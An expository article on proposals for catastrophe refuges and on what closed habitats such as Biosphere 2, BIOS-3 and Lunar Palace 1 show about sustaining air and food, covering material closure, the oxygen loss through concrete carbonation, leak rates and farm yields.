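# Closed Ecological Habitats and the Feasibility of Isolated, Self-Sustaining Refuges

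## The refuge proposal and the habitats that bear on it

In the literature on catastrophic risk, a refuge is a place designed to make a small group especially likely to survive a global catastrophe and help recovery afterwards. Writers consider catastrophes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Unlike an ordinary disaster shelter, which is meant to protect as many people as possible for days or months, a refuge would hold perhaps a hundred people, possibly for years. Its main value would be the population that this group could later found or help to rebuild.

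There is no public record that anyone has built such a refuge. The closest evidence comes from closed habitats, sealed living spaces that exchange energy and information with the outside but little or no matter. Further evidence comes from Antarctic stations in winter and from the mock spacecraft and planetary bases where researchers rehearse long space missions. People in these places live cut off from everyone else, mostly on supplies that arrived before they did.

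### Who proposed refuges, and why

The case for refuges starts from how much worse extinction is than a near miss. A disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity leaves people who may recover; a disaster that kills everybody also removes every later generation. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, puts this in terms of cost. Refuges look like poor value per life saved, and could still be very good value per future generation allowed to exist. (Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born has little reason to look past the cost per life saved.)

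In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Hanson (2007) added a statistical argument. He noted that the severity $S$ of many kinds of disaster roughly follows a power law, $P(S>s)=ks^{-\alpha}$. For deaths in wars, the exponent $\alpha$ is about 0.41. When the exponent is below one, most expected deaths come from the rarest and largest events, so anyone who worries about wars should worry most about the largest ones.

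Deaths cannot exceed the total population $T$, though, so the curve must bend, and whether refuges are worth anything depends on how it bends. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster either leaves a large part of humanity alive or kills everyone. Hardly any disaster ends near the borderline, so a few extra survivors would almost never matter. If people differ a lot in their ability to resist, because of distance, stockpiles or health, the result changes. Hanson models this case by letting deaths $D$ follow $1/D = 1/S + 1/T$. The number of survivors is then $T-D = T^2/(S+T)$, which for extreme events is close to $T^2/S$, and the chance that fewer than $s$ people survive is proportional to $s^{\alpha}$, so some disasters would leave a population just above or just below the minimum that humanity needs. In Hanson's example, halving that minimum has the same effect as making such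 disasters about 25 percent rarer ($2^{-0.41}\approx 0.75$).

Hanson calls the analysis very crude. Its weakness is that no data exist for events that killed most of humanity, so the shape of the curve near the borderline is a guess. Beckstead adds that physics limits the size of some disasters. Rock breaks before it can store the energy for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6, and an earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 without coming close to a global catastrophe. This objection rules out earthquakes, and probably hurricanes, as threats on that scale, but it does not apply to wars or plagues.

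Hanson imagined "secret rooms deep in a mine", with supplies, a way to watch the surface and a way to keep others out. Jason Matheny made a similar proposal in *Risk Analysis* in 2007, arguing that refuges on Earth would probably be cheaper than refuges in space. He knew of no refuge that was remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied. A year later, Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny connected the idea to closed habitats in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?* They granted that Biosphere 2, the best known of these habitats, "may inspire giggles", but argued that working refuges would guard against unforeseen hazards as well as recognized ones.

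In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Jebari (2014) proposes a refuge against unforeseen hazards, borrowing the idea of a safety barrier from engineering. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in ways they did not predict, so they add independent barriers, each sufficient on its own. An isolated population would be such a barrier for humanity. Jebari's proposal is the most concrete in the early literature. About 150 people of fertile age would live underground, far from cities, with a small nuclear reactor and enough provisions and food production for at least a few decades. The refuge would be occupied all the time, because people fleeing to it after an alarm could bring in a pathogen with a long incubation period. Since few would volunteer for life, the state would draft residents by lot, as it drafts jurors, quarantine them for a few weeks and replace them every year or so. If a catastrophe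 occurred during their term, people drafted for a year might have to stay for thirty.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, turned these sketches into a list of ten design qualities:

- isolation from the catastrophe and its aftermath
- secrecy, as protection against outsiders who survive
- self-sufficiency
- a continuous population, since nobody can predict the timing
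- accessibility for people who are not yet inside
- desirability, so that people want to live there
- pleasantness during the stay
- monitoring of the outside world, which helps residents decide when to leave
- a founder population large enough to repopulate the world
- resources for civilization, such as seeds, tools and libraries

Some of these conflict. A refuge that outsiders can easily reach is harder to keep secret, and every late arrival weakens its isolation.

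Baum and colleagues propose surface-independence, meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface, as the gold standard for refuges. A refuge could achieve this underground, under water or in space, but it must then provide everything people normally get from the surface. It has to make or store all its food, and an underground refuge must also transfer its waste heat to rock, groundwater or ice to avoid overheating.

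Baum later took a broader view of isolation, at least for pandemics. According to Energy Daily's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?* (2022), a paper Baum worked on treats China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19 and suggests that a refuge may not need geographic isolation. A whole country with closed borders and a room in a mine can both be called refuges, but they are so different that evidence that one works is weak evidence about the other.

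### When a refuge would make a difference

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilization recover in a way that outsiders could not manage alone. The special case for the refuge depends on all three being true.

The requirement that outsiders could not manage alone is hard to meet because many people already live in something like a refuge, and a purpose-built one has to add something to what already exists. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers. An American nuclear submarine usually carries a crew of over 100 and can stay under water for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern infrastructure.

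Beckstead then asks, for each catastrophe in the literature, whether a refuge would help. In what Beckstead calls overkill scenarios, the people in the refuge die as well. These include self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the biosphere, the more exotic physics accidents, and runaway AI. In underkill scenarios, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, so many people and resources remain that nobody needs the refuge. Climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts form a separate group because they damage the environment for so long that waiting underground does not solve the problem.

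Much of the argument for refuges concerns catastrophes that only the people inside would survive. Beckstead finds just two candidates. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, which would have to reach even uncontacted peoples. The other is the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon whose casing turns into radioactive cobalt-60 (half-life 5.26 years) and could in theory make the surface lethal for decades. No public record shows that anyone has built one, and analysts doubt that the cobalt would spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

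In the remaining scenarios, global food crises and social collapse, a refuge would hold a negligible share of the surviving people and supplies. Even if only one person in 10,000 survived a collapse, that would be about 800,000 people at today's population. The refuge's advantage over other survivors might be that its members would already be together, with food, tools and skills in one place, and out of reach of the fighting over what remains. Beckstead considers this the most promising use of refuges but somewhat doubts that they would play a crucial role, since a survivalist community or an armed group holding a grain elevator could serve the same purpose.

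Jebari's argument from unforeseen disasters falls outside this sorting, which covers only scenarios that people have thought of. Beckstead replies that the reasons refuges fail in the known cases seem general, because disasters tend to do too much or too little damage for a refuge to matter, or to work through hunger and collapse. This is a reasonable default assumption, but it generalizes from fewer than twenty scenarios, and Beckstead concedes that the possibility cannot be ruled out. The analysis also omits combinations of catastrophes, such as a pandemic followed by an asteroid impact. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to build refuges, but does not show that refuges are useless.

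Almost all the evidence from closed habitats and isolated stations concerns one part of Beckstead's bet, whether people inside a refuge could stay alive. It doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, and it shows very little about what a group could do for the world after coming out.

### The habitats

BIOS-3 was part of the Soviet space programme's effort to develop life support for cosmonauts, most likely on the Moon or Mars. Biophysicists at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia finished it in 1972. It is an underground box of welded stainless steel, 14 by 9 by 2.5 metres, with four compartments, including one for the crew. Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky (1997), in *Bios-3*, describe three full-scale crewed runs: six months in 1972–73 with a crew of three; four months in 1976–77 with three men, one of whom left early; and five months in 1983–84 with two men. The Institute of Biophysics' *BIOS-3* page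 gives ten crewed closures, presumably because it includes shorter or partial ones.

Biosphere 2, in Oracle, Arizona, was a much larger project. It covered 1.2 hectares, cost about 150 million dollars and held a small ocean, marshes, a rainforest, a savanna, a desert, a farm and living quarters under glass, with roughly 3,800 catalogued species. According to Allen and Nelson's *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (1999), the first mission ran from 26 September 1991 to 26 September 1993, with a crew of eight that included Nelson. Seven people began a second mission in 1994, which was planned to last ten and a half months. New management took over the project in June and ended the mission on 6 September, after about six months.

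Accounts differ on what Biosphere 2 was for. Allen and Nelson describe it as a laboratory for studying global ecological processes and a test of whether an artificial biosphere could maintain its air, water, soils and species while supporting a crew. The publicity stressed space colonies. Salisbury and colleagues find this ironic because the structure was too flimsy to stand on the Moon or Mars, and they infer from the design that the builders mainly wanted to understand the Earth. Some of the thinking around the project also concerned catastrophe. Edge Effects' *Biosphere 2* quotes a 1989 book by Dorion Sagan and Lynn Margulis that describes populated biospheres on Mars as "protection in case of nuclear war", though neither Biosphere 2 mission tested such a use.

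Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, was built to develop life support for a lunar base. It has two plant cabins and a living cabin, with a total floor area of 160 square metres and a volume of 500 cubic metres. Three people lived in it for 105 days in 2014, and eight volunteers, in two groups of four, took turns living there during a 370-day run in 2017–18. The first group stayed for 60 days and the second for the next 200. The first group then returned for 105 days, which the organisers extended by five without warning as a psychological test. The team included crew changes and power cuts in the run because a real base would have to cope with both.

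Antarctic stations exist for research in fields such as astronomy, glaciology and climate science, and to maintain a national presence. The United States has kept people at the South Pole continuously since the summer of 1956–57, and in recent years about 40 have usually stayed through the winter. Concordia, a French and Italian station on the high inland ice, has had winter crews of around a dozen since 2005. At both stations, the winter-over, when nobody can normally reach or relieve the crew, lasts eight or nine months. The stations rely on fuel and food delivered earlier by ship and aircraft, so they provide evidence about isolation, storage and group behavior, but not about closed ecology.

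Researchers use analog missions, which imitate the confinement, workload and communication delay of a space mission, to study how these conditions affect a crew. In Mars-500, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow in 2010–11. In the first mission of NASA's CHAPEA programme, four people spent 378 days in a simulated Mars base in Houston in 2023–24. Jebari recommends that refuge designers use data from Mars-500 and from polar stations.

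Jebari specifies 150 people for a few decades, and sealed habitats have held far fewer people for far less time. The largest crew was eight, apart from a few hours when crews overlapped, and the longest closure was two years. The South Pole station comes closer to 150 people, but a relief flight arrives every spring.

Nobody designed any of these habitats to test survival of a catastrophe, and in every one the crew could count on a working outside world. BIOS-3 was underground but depended heavily on the surface. Its crew could get out within 20 seconds, and technicians could change its lamps from outside. A hydroelectric plant 30 kilometres away supplied about 400 kilowatts, and water from the Yenisei River carried off the heat. None of these experiments ran the test Hanson suggested in 2007, which was to isolate groups near refuges for long periods and see whether the residents could go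 back to a simple, sustainable life afterwards.

### Material closure and what it hides

Teams that run closed habitats often sum up their results in one percentage, material closure: the share of the mass a crew consumes that the habitat regenerates, without bringing it in or drawing it from stores. As a formula,

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{mass supplied from outside or from stores}}{\text{mass consumed}}$$

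Two habitats with the same $C$ can need very different amounts of stores. If 100 people each use 15 kg of food, oxygen and water a day, including washing water, they consume 5,475 tonnes in ten years. The Beihang team reported a closure of 98.2 percent for the 370-day run in Lunar Palace 1. At that level, the refuge would need about 99 tonnes of stores for the decade. At 91 percent, a value assumed for comparison, it would need about 493 tonnes, or five times as much.

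The problem with the 15 kg figure is that nearly all of it is water, which is comparatively easy to clean and reuse. In *Closed Ecological Systems, Space Life Support and Biospherics*, Nelson, Pechurkin and colleagues (2009) put a person's daily needs at 0.6 kg of dry food, 0.9 kg of oxygen, 1.8 kg of drinking water and 2.3 kg of sanitary water, a total of 5.6 kg. Another 16.8 kg of domestic water brings the figure to 22.4 kg. The assumed 15 kg lies between these totals.

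At 98.2 percent closure, the habitat in the example may import 0.27 kg per person per day. If it recycles all its oxygen and water, the whole of that allowance can be food, and 0.27 kg is 45 percent of what a person eats. So a refuge could fail to grow almost half its food and still report 98.2 percent. Counting more washing water makes the score more flattering still, though nothing about the food supply has changed:

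| Consumption counted, per person per day | Closure if the habitat grows no food at all | Share of food it can import at 98.2% closure |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 kg (no domestic water) | 89.3% | 17% |
| 15 kg (the assumed example) | 96.0% | 45% |
| 22.4 kg (all domestic water) | 97.3% | 67% |

The table assumes complete recycling of oxygen and water and counts food by dry weight.

The Krasnoyarsk group saw the same effect in the 1960s. Its first system, BIOS-1, used a tank of algae to renew the air for one person, and Salisbury and colleagues put its closure at about 20 percent. By 1968 the group had raised closure to 80 to 85 percent by recycling water alone. To raise it further, the group added wheat and vegetables, because people could hardly live on the algae. Lunar Palace 1 had a closure of 98.2 percent. Its crew recycled all of their oxygen and water but grew only 73 percent of their food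 by dry weight, and the rest came from outside.

For a refuge, the composition of the missing mass matters more than its size. If the 99 tonnes in the example are water, the group needs 27 litres a day, which a small well could supply. If they are food, then before the refuge is sealed the group must store 45 percent of everything it will eat in ten years. The formula counts only what people eat, drink, breathe and wash with, so it omits replacement lamps, pumps and door seals.

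## Air: oxygen, carbon dioxide and leaks

Oxygen is the only supply counted in material closure that a crew cannot ration. If the oxygen supply falters, the time the crew has to respond depends mostly on how much air the habitat holds and what else inside is using oxygen.

### The gas loop

The loop rests on one reaction that runs in both directions:

$$\text{CO}_2 + \text{H}_2\text{O} \rightleftharpoons \text{CH}_2\text{O} + \text{O}_2$$

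From left to right, the equation describes photosynthesis, in which plants use light to turn carbon dioxide and water into organic matter (abbreviated CH₂O) and oxygen. From right to left, it describes respiration. People respire the food they eat, soil microbes respire compost, manure and dead roots, and plants respire too. Each molecule of oxygen used yields roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide. If respiration slightly exceeds photosynthesis in a sealed space, oxygen falls and carbon dioxide rises day after day.

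In an ordinary sealed room, carbon dioxide buildup becomes dangerous before oxygen loss does. Outside air contains about 209,000 parts per million (ppm) of oxygen, and it contained about 350 ppm of carbon dioxide when Biosphere 2 closed. If respiration converts one percentage point of the air from oxygen to carbon dioxide, the crew will not notice the missing oxygen, but carbon dioxide will be at about thirty times its normal level.

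Small habitats also cycle carbon quickly, because they hold a lot of living and dead matter relative to their air. Nelson, Dempster and colleagues (1994), in *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System*, estimated that the soil of Biosphere 2 held 540,000 kg of organic carbon and its living things 10,000 kg, while the air held about 100 kg. Carbon dioxide stayed in that air for about four days, compared with about three years in the Earth's atmosphere. Its concentration usually rose and fell by 500 to 600 ppm between night and day, and the effect of individual passing clouds was visible in the daily graphs.

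The seasons had a larger effect. *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere* (Nelson, Burgess and colleagues, 1993) reports that carbon dioxide averaged 2,466 ppm in December 1991 and 1,060 ppm in June 1992. The light outside was 16.8 moles of photons per square metre per day in December and 53.7 in June. According to Allen and Nelson, the enclosure needed about 25 to take up as much carbon dioxide as it gave off, so in midwinter it gave off more than it took up. The glass and its steel frame blocked more than half the light, and both years were unusually cloudy. The daily high for carbon dioxide reached 2,800 ppm in the first winter and 4,200 ppm in the second.

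The designers expected these swings, and the crew worked to limit them. They cooled the enclosure at night to slow respiration, largely stopped making compost from November to January, watered the desert early so its plants would grow, and pruned fast-growing plants, storing the cuttings dry so they would not rot. They also had a chemical scrubber that could lower carbon dioxide by about 100 ppm in a day. It absorbed the gas in sodium hydroxide, then used lime to turn it into calcium carbonate, the main mineral in limestone. A furnace was supposed to heat the calcium carbonate to 950 °C to release the gas in brighter months, when plants could use it, but the furnace failed.

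### How Biosphere 2 lost its oxygen

Nobody had expected the oxygen in Biosphere 2 to fall. It was at 20.9 percent when the crew entered in September 1991 and about 18 percent by the end of January 1992. From late April 1992 it fell by about a quarter of a percentage point a month. *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008) gives a level of about 14.4 percent in mid-January 1993, 475 days after closure.

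In September 1992 the oxygen level was 16 percent, equivalent to the air at an altitude of 3,300 metres. Medical examinations had not yet found the rise in red blood cells that marks adaptation to altitude. By the time the level reached 14 percent, the crew had headaches and fatigue. Rosen (2015), in *Benchmarks*, reports that the crew's physician, Roy Walford, could not complete a simple mathematical task. The managers then pumped in pure oxygen over several weeks, raising the level to about 19.5 percent. An increase of that size takes roughly 15 tonnes of oxygen in a building that large. By the end of the mission, eight months later, the level had drifted down to 18.3 percent.

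Allen, Nelson and Alling, in *The Legacy of Biosphere 2 for the Study of Biospherics*, list as a discovery that people can stay healthy and productive on less oxygen. That may be true at 16 percent oxygen, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that a doctor became unable to do arithmetic.

By the one-for-one rule, losing 6.5 percentage points of oxygen should have added about 65,000 ppm of carbon dioxide to the air, far more than people can tolerate, yet the level never passed 4,200 ppm. The scrubber had removed less than one percentage point in the first winter, so either something else had taken up roughly five points of carbon dioxide or the oxygen had never become carbon dioxide. In 1994 Nelson and colleagues still listed both possibilities. Microbes might have produced carbon dioxide that then turned into carbonate, or iron, sulfur or nitrogen compounds in the soil might have bound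 the oxygen directly.

Jeff Severinghaus, then a graduate student at Columbia University, found the answer with the geochemist Wally Broecker and other colleagues, and they published it in 1994. It has two steps. The builders had packed the soil with compost and peat to boost food production, and microbes respired this material faster than the dimly lit plants could make up for:

$$\text{CH}_2\text{O} + \text{O}_2 \rightarrow \text{CO}_2 + \text{H}_2\text{O}$$

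The carbon dioxide then reacted with calcium hydroxide in the structural concrete, which the builders had left unsealed:

$$\text{Ca(OH)}_2 + \text{CO}_2 \rightarrow \text{CaCO}_3 + \text{H}_2\text{O}$$

One reaction produces carbon dioxide and the other consumes it, so together they use up oxygen and form calcium carbonate. This is why oxygen fell without a matching rise in carbon dioxide. All concrete absorbs carbon dioxide this way, but usually slowly. Grant Hawkins, the lead developer of a computer simulation of Biosphere 2, estimates that concrete can absorb more than ten times as much at the carbon dioxide levels inside as at those outside. Sea water and chalky soils also absorbed some of the gas.

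Two kinds of evidence suggest that the concrete absorbed carbon dioxide. After the mission, Severinghaus and Broecker compared cores drilled from concrete inside and outside the building, and the inside cores had changed chemically much more, and to a far greater depth. *Simulation of community metabolism and atmospheric carbon dioxide and oxygen concentrations* (Engel and Odum, 1999) notes that Severinghaus also used carbon isotopes to estimate how much carbon dioxide the concrete had absorbed. Plants take up carbon-12 slightly more readily than the heavier carbon-13, so organic matter, and the carbon dioxide that microbes make from it, contains about 2 percent less carbon-13 than ordinary limestone. Carbonate with this lower carbon-13 content must have formed from respired carbon dioxide rather than come from limestone in the original concrete mix.

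The loss came to roughly 17 tonnes of oxygen. Eight people use about 3.4 tonnes in 475 days, so the crew would account for only a fifth of the loss even if plants had replaced none of the oxygen the crew used. Converting 17 tonnes of oxygen to carbon dioxide takes about 6.4 tonnes of carbon, or only 1.2 percent of the organic carbon in the soil. The rest could in principle have used up all the oxygen in the building many times over.

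### Why leaks hide such faults

The team could follow this loss only because the building was so tight. Dempster, who designed its sealing, describes the effect of a leak with one equation. If $C$ is the concentration of a gas inside, $C_a$ its concentration outside, $r$ the fraction of the air exchanged per unit of time and $f(t)$ the change that processes inside would cause on their own, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,(C_a - C) + f(t)$$

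When oxygen disappears at a constant rate $L$, the level settles where the leak brings in oxygen as fast as the habitat loses it:

$$C_a - C = \frac{L}{r}$$

The average loss in Biosphere 2 was about 140 ppm a day, or 5.1 percentage points a year. With one full exchange of air a year, the deficit would have stopped growing at about 5.1 points. Faster leaks would have shrunk it to almost nothing:

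| Leak rate | Steady oxygen deficit | Oxygen settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year (upper bound for Biosphere 2) | none within a survivable range | – |
| 100% a year | 5.1 points | 15.8% |
| 1% a day | 1.4 points | 19.5% |
| 1.9% a day (NASA's plant chamber at its tightest) | 0.7 points | 20.2% |
| 10% a day (the same chamber at its leakiest) | 0.14 points | 20.8% |

Oxygen takes time to reach its steady level, and at one exchange a year it would still have been at about 17 percent on day 475. Dempster's simulation, which uses the measured curve instead of a constant loss, similarly finds that a leak of 1 percent a day would have hidden the decline. A good sensor would still register the drop of 1.4 percentage points, but the crew would not feel it. The operators could not work out how fast the habitat was using up its oxygen unless they knew the leak rate precisely.

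For a refuge, this means that a trial in a leaky building is a poor test of its air. Suppose a group lives in its refuge for two years at a leak rate of 1 percent a day, finds the air good, and seals the place properly only when a catastrophe arrives. It may then discover the fault for the first time, with nobody outside to send in oxygen. (A refuge that can filter outside air has a way around this, as long as its filters stop whatever the hazard is.)

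Tight sealing is difficult. The air inside expands when it warms or becomes more humid, or when the outside pressure falls, and some of it leaks out through any small hole. Later it contracts and draws outside air in. If a rigid shell has no holes, the pressure builds instead, and Dempster estimates that the shell would have to withstand about 5,000 pascals, or 100 pounds per square foot. Biosphere 2 instead had two "lungs", chambers with flexible membranes that rose and fell with the volume of the air and kept the pressure difference within about 8 pascals. Its 80 kilometres of caulked joints and 16 kilometres of welds leaked as much as a single hole 19 millimetres across.

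The team checked the figure in two ways. They raised the pressure, watched how fast the lungs deflated and used that to calculate the leak at normal pressure. They also released traces of sulfur hexafluoride, helium and krypton and measured how quickly outside air diluted them. Both methods gave a leak rate of less than 10 percent a year. The building lost about a tenth of its air to the pressure experiments in the first four months, and the operators replaced it in a single injection in December 1991. An underground refuge would have steadier temperatures than a greenhouse in Arizona, and rock or thick steel can withstand more pressure than glass, but its designers would still have to account for changes in atmospheric pressure.

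### How long the air lasts

If the plants stop working, the crew lives on its buffer, the stock of oxygen already in the air. The time before oxygen falls by a given fraction $\Delta C$ is

$$t = \frac{V\,\rho\,\Delta C}{n\,m}$$

where $V$ is the volume of the air, $\rho$ the density of oxygen (about 1.33 kg per cubic metre at room temperature and sea-level pressure), $n$ the number of people and $m$ the 0.9 kg that each uses in a day. BIOS-3 had a volume of 315 cubic metres and a crew of up to three. A fall from 21 to 16 percent releases 21 kg of oxygen for their use, and at 2.7 kg a day that lasts just under eight days.

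Carbon dioxide would become dangerous to the crew before then. It would rise by about 0.64 percentage points a day and within 20 hours would pass 5,300 ppm, a limit NASA has set for the International Space Station. It would reach 2 percent after about three days. After about six days it would reach 4 percent, which the American workplace-safety institute NIOSH classes as immediately dangerous to life or health.

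The same calculation for Biosphere 2, with 200,000 cubic metres of air and eight people, gives about five years, but it omits the other organisms, which used far more oxygen than the crew. In early 1995 Engel and Odum estimated that everything living in the enclosure respired about 25 grams of oxygen per square metre per day. Over roughly 9,100 square metres this comes to about 230 kg a day, some thirty times what a crew of eight uses. Without sunlight, oxygen would have fallen by five percentage points in about two months at that rate, and carbon dioxide would have passed 5,000 ppm in about a week. The normal overnight rise in carbon dioxide of 500 to 600 ppm fits that estimate. A large volume of air therefore gives a crew more time only if the designers don't fill the enclosure with soil and vegetation that also respire.

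Jebari's refuge for 150 people would need 15,750 cubic metres of air to match the eight days of BIOS-3. That would fill a tunnel five metres wide, five metres high and 630 metres long.

### Gas control in BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace 1

In Moscow in 1961, Yevgeny Shepelev became the first person to live on air from a biological system when about 30 litres of algae supplied him for a day. In BIOS-3, algae and crops grown in nutrient solution under lamps regenerated almost all of the air.

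The crew's air was nevertheless poor by current standards. *Modeling of Gas Exchange in the BIOS‑3 Closed Ecosystem* (Saltykov, Barkhatov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the longest experiments carbon dioxide in the living quarters stayed at 1 to 2 percent, two to four times NASA's limit. Saltykov and colleagues find the steady level puzzling because wheat and vegetables cannot use more than about 0.15 percent carbon dioxide. Above that, a further rise does not make the plants grow faster and bring the level back down.

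They propose two explanations for the steady carbon dioxide level. The gas may have been unevenly spread, with much less in the plant compartments than in the living quarters, or the crew may have produced less of it as the level approached 1.5 percent, as other researchers have described. Their computer model reproduces the steady level with either mechanism, so it cannot show which one occurred. Leakage may also have helped keep the level steady. Nelson and colleagues give leak rates of 1 to 10 percent a day for earlier systems such as BIOS-3. With carbon dioxide at 1.5 percent throughout the building, a leak of 10 percent a day would remove nearly a quarter of what three people exhale, while a leak of 1 percent would remove about 2 percent. If BIOS-3 leaked at close to 10 percent a day, it is weak evidence that plants alone can keep air stable for months.

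Lunar Palace 1 is better evidence because it leaked only 0.043 percent of its air a day, or about 16 percent a year. Over the 370-day run, oxygen stayed between 20.1 and 21.5 percent with no gas supplied from outside. Carbon dioxide averaged 1,241 ppm but ranged from 246 to 4,131 ppm, with two long peaks.

The first peak began when the second group replaced the first on day 60. The newcomers exhaled about 10 percent more carbon dioxide, and the system took about two months to adjust. The Beihang team found that levels above 3,000 ppm slowed the plants, so still more of the gas built up. This is worse than the saturation in BIOS-3, because beyond a certain point the plants' response makes the imbalance larger. The researchers caused the second peak, between days 200 and 260, by suppressing the wheat's growth to see whether the system would recover.

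In both cases the level came down after the operators changed the hours of light in the plant cabins and the rate at which the waste unit fermented straw and faeces. The team credits the system with correcting itself, which it did after small disturbances, but lowering the long peaks required operators who knew which processes to speed up and which to slow down.

In the final month the researchers cut the power for two, three and four hours. Carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 ppm an hour and returned to a steady level within 12 to 24 hours after the power came back. Four people breathing in 500 cubic metres would add about 225 ppm an hour, so most of the rise came from the crew. At the measured rate, an outage starting from 600 ppm would pass NASA's limit after 15 to 19 hours. These outages were therefore a fairly mild test, and a refuge should expect some failures that take longer than four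 hours to repair.

The claim that the crew recycled all its oxygen also needs qualifying, because the crew brought in 27 percent of its food, and eating that food turned oxygen into carbon dioxide just as eating home-grown food did. The plants had to fix this additional carbon, and it had to accumulate outside the crew's bodies. As Nelson and colleagues pointed out in 2009, a wheat plot large enough to feed one person gives off more oxygen than that person uses, because the plants also grow stems, leaves and roots. Burning or composting this straw uses up the surplus. The Beihang team recovered 67 percent of its solid waste and compressed and stored part of the fermented remains. By simple accounting, a habitat with steady oxygen accumulates about as much carbon in waste as it imports in food. A refuge whose residents eat some stored grain while its plants renew the air will need dry storage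 for a growing amount of straw, because rotting straw consumes oxygen.

### Trace gases

People, plants, soil, paint and plastics release small amounts of other gases, which a sealed building traps. NASA identified 300 to 400 of them in the cabins of Apollo, Skylab and the Space Shuttle. In Biosphere 2 the team found 130 in the first ten months. The BIOS-3 group used catalytic burners to destroy such gases, and the designers of Biosphere 2 planned to use soil. Pumps could push all the building's air through the farm's soil in about a day, so that microbes would break down methane, carbon monoxide and ethylene. The crew did not need the pumps in the first year, perhaps because ordinary contact between air and soil was enough. In Lunar Palace 1 the team tracked twelve harmful gases. All stayed below the limits for Chinese nuclear submarines, but acrolein, probably from cooking, and ozone, possibly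 from ultraviolet lamps, slightly exceeded American and Russian limits for spacecraft.

Nitrous oxide was an exception to the good results in Biosphere 2, rising throughout the mission. Soil microbes produce the gas, and Biosphere 2 lacked the strong ultraviolet light that destroys it high in the open atmosphere. Macmillan's *A desert experiment gone awry*, a textbook chapter, quotes an interim report warning that the level could reduce vitamin B12 synthesis enough to damage the brain. The builders' figures for the increase disagree. Allen and Nelson give about 40 ppm a year, while Allen and colleagues give 34 ppm a month. The second figure was probably meant to be per year, which would nearly match the first. Any sealed refuge with fertile soil would face the same build-up and need a way to remove the gas.

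### Was the oxygen loss a fixable design error?

Allen and colleagues treat the oxygen loss as something that designers now know to plan for, and there are good reasons to agree. The chemistry is well understood, and later managers coated the concrete to limit the reaction. The loss also slowed, from about 240 ppm a day in the first four months to about 80 in the second half of 1992 and about 50 after the injection. They quote the ecologist H. T. Odum, who thought that soil respiration was gradually declining and that plant growth would eventually match it. Some of the slowing was seasonal, though, since the last eight months included a spring and a summer.

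Coating the concrete without making other changes would have made matters worse, because the concrete was removing carbon dioxide that would otherwise have stayed in the air. The amount it removed was most of five percentage points, several times the 5,000 ppm that the operators allowed. The scrubber could not have made up the difference. It removed at most 100 ppm a day, while oxygen loss averaged 140 ppm a day and was more than twice the scrubber's capacity in the first months. A larger scrubber would have protected the crew from carbon dioxide, but without a working furnace it would have locked up the oxygen in calcium carbonate, just as the concrete did.

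The underlying problem was that respiration exceeded photosynthesis over the full year. Correcting that takes either more light or less organic matter in the soil, but the rich soil fed the crops and helped to clean the air. It is unclear whether the balance would have corrected itself. For January and February 1995, more than a year after the first crew left, Engel and Odum still found respiration of 25 grams of oxygen per square metre per day against production of 23, equivalent to an oxygen loss of about 100 ppm a day. But light was low in those months, and the daily estimates varied so widely that a difference of 2 grams means little.

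A long closure of the same building with the concrete coated and the soil changed would settle the question, but nobody has tried it. The second mission ended after six months, and later alterations raised the leak rate to 1 to 2 percent a day, enough to hide a repeat of the original oxygen loss. Lunar Palace 1 avoided the problem for a year, but it used a different design, with lamps, trays of nutrient solution and small amounts of growing medium instead of metres of soil.

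Replacing lost oxygen would be easier than removing carbon dioxide at the same pace, or than noticing a slow loss early enough to look for its cause. A refuge with power and water can make oxygen by electrolysis, as the International Space Station does. At roughly 6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, replacing a loss of 140 ppm a day in a building the size of Biosphere 2 would take about 10 kilowatts, just over 1 percent of Biosphere 2's average electricity use of 800 kilowatts.

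## Food: growing it and storing it

A crew has much longer to respond to a food shortage than to bad air. The eight people in Biosphere 2 were short of food for most of their first year and lost 15 percent of their combined weight in six months, but they kept the building running. A refuge could survive a bad harvest in the same way. In the long run, though, each resident needs about 0.62 kg of dry food a day, and the designers have to decide how much to grow and how much to store.

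### The farm in Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2 had about 2,000 square metres of farm, or 250 per person. *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996) describes 18 soil plots, which the crew replanted three or four times a year, an orchard, goats, chickens and, at first, pigs. Silverstone was a member of the crew and managed the food. Over two years the farm produced 1,823 kcal per person per day, 27 percent of it from sweet potatoes and 12 percent from bananas. The crew ate 2,216 kcal per person per day, so they grew 82 percent of their calories, which the project usually rounds to 80.

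The rest came from stores. According to the Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014), these were seed stock and crops that people had grown and stored inside before the closure. The missing 393 kcal a day adds up to about 670 kg of dry grain over the mission. Rosen recounts that the press treated the dried grain as a reason to doubt that the experiment was really closed. A refuge can reasonably stock up before sealing the door. It is more worrying that the farm could not feed its crew and did worse in the second year.

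Nelson and colleagues published the first-year harvest separately, so the second-year harvest can be found by subtracting it from the two-year total. Grain fell from 440 kg to about 220 kg. The whole harvest supplied roughly 1,900 kcal per person per day in the first year and 1,750 in the second, while intake rose from about 2,125 to 2,300. By this rough estimate, stored food made up a tenth of the diet in the first year and a quarter in the second. These harvests do not fit the Biosphere Foundation's statement that the farm became more capable of growing all the food as it matured.

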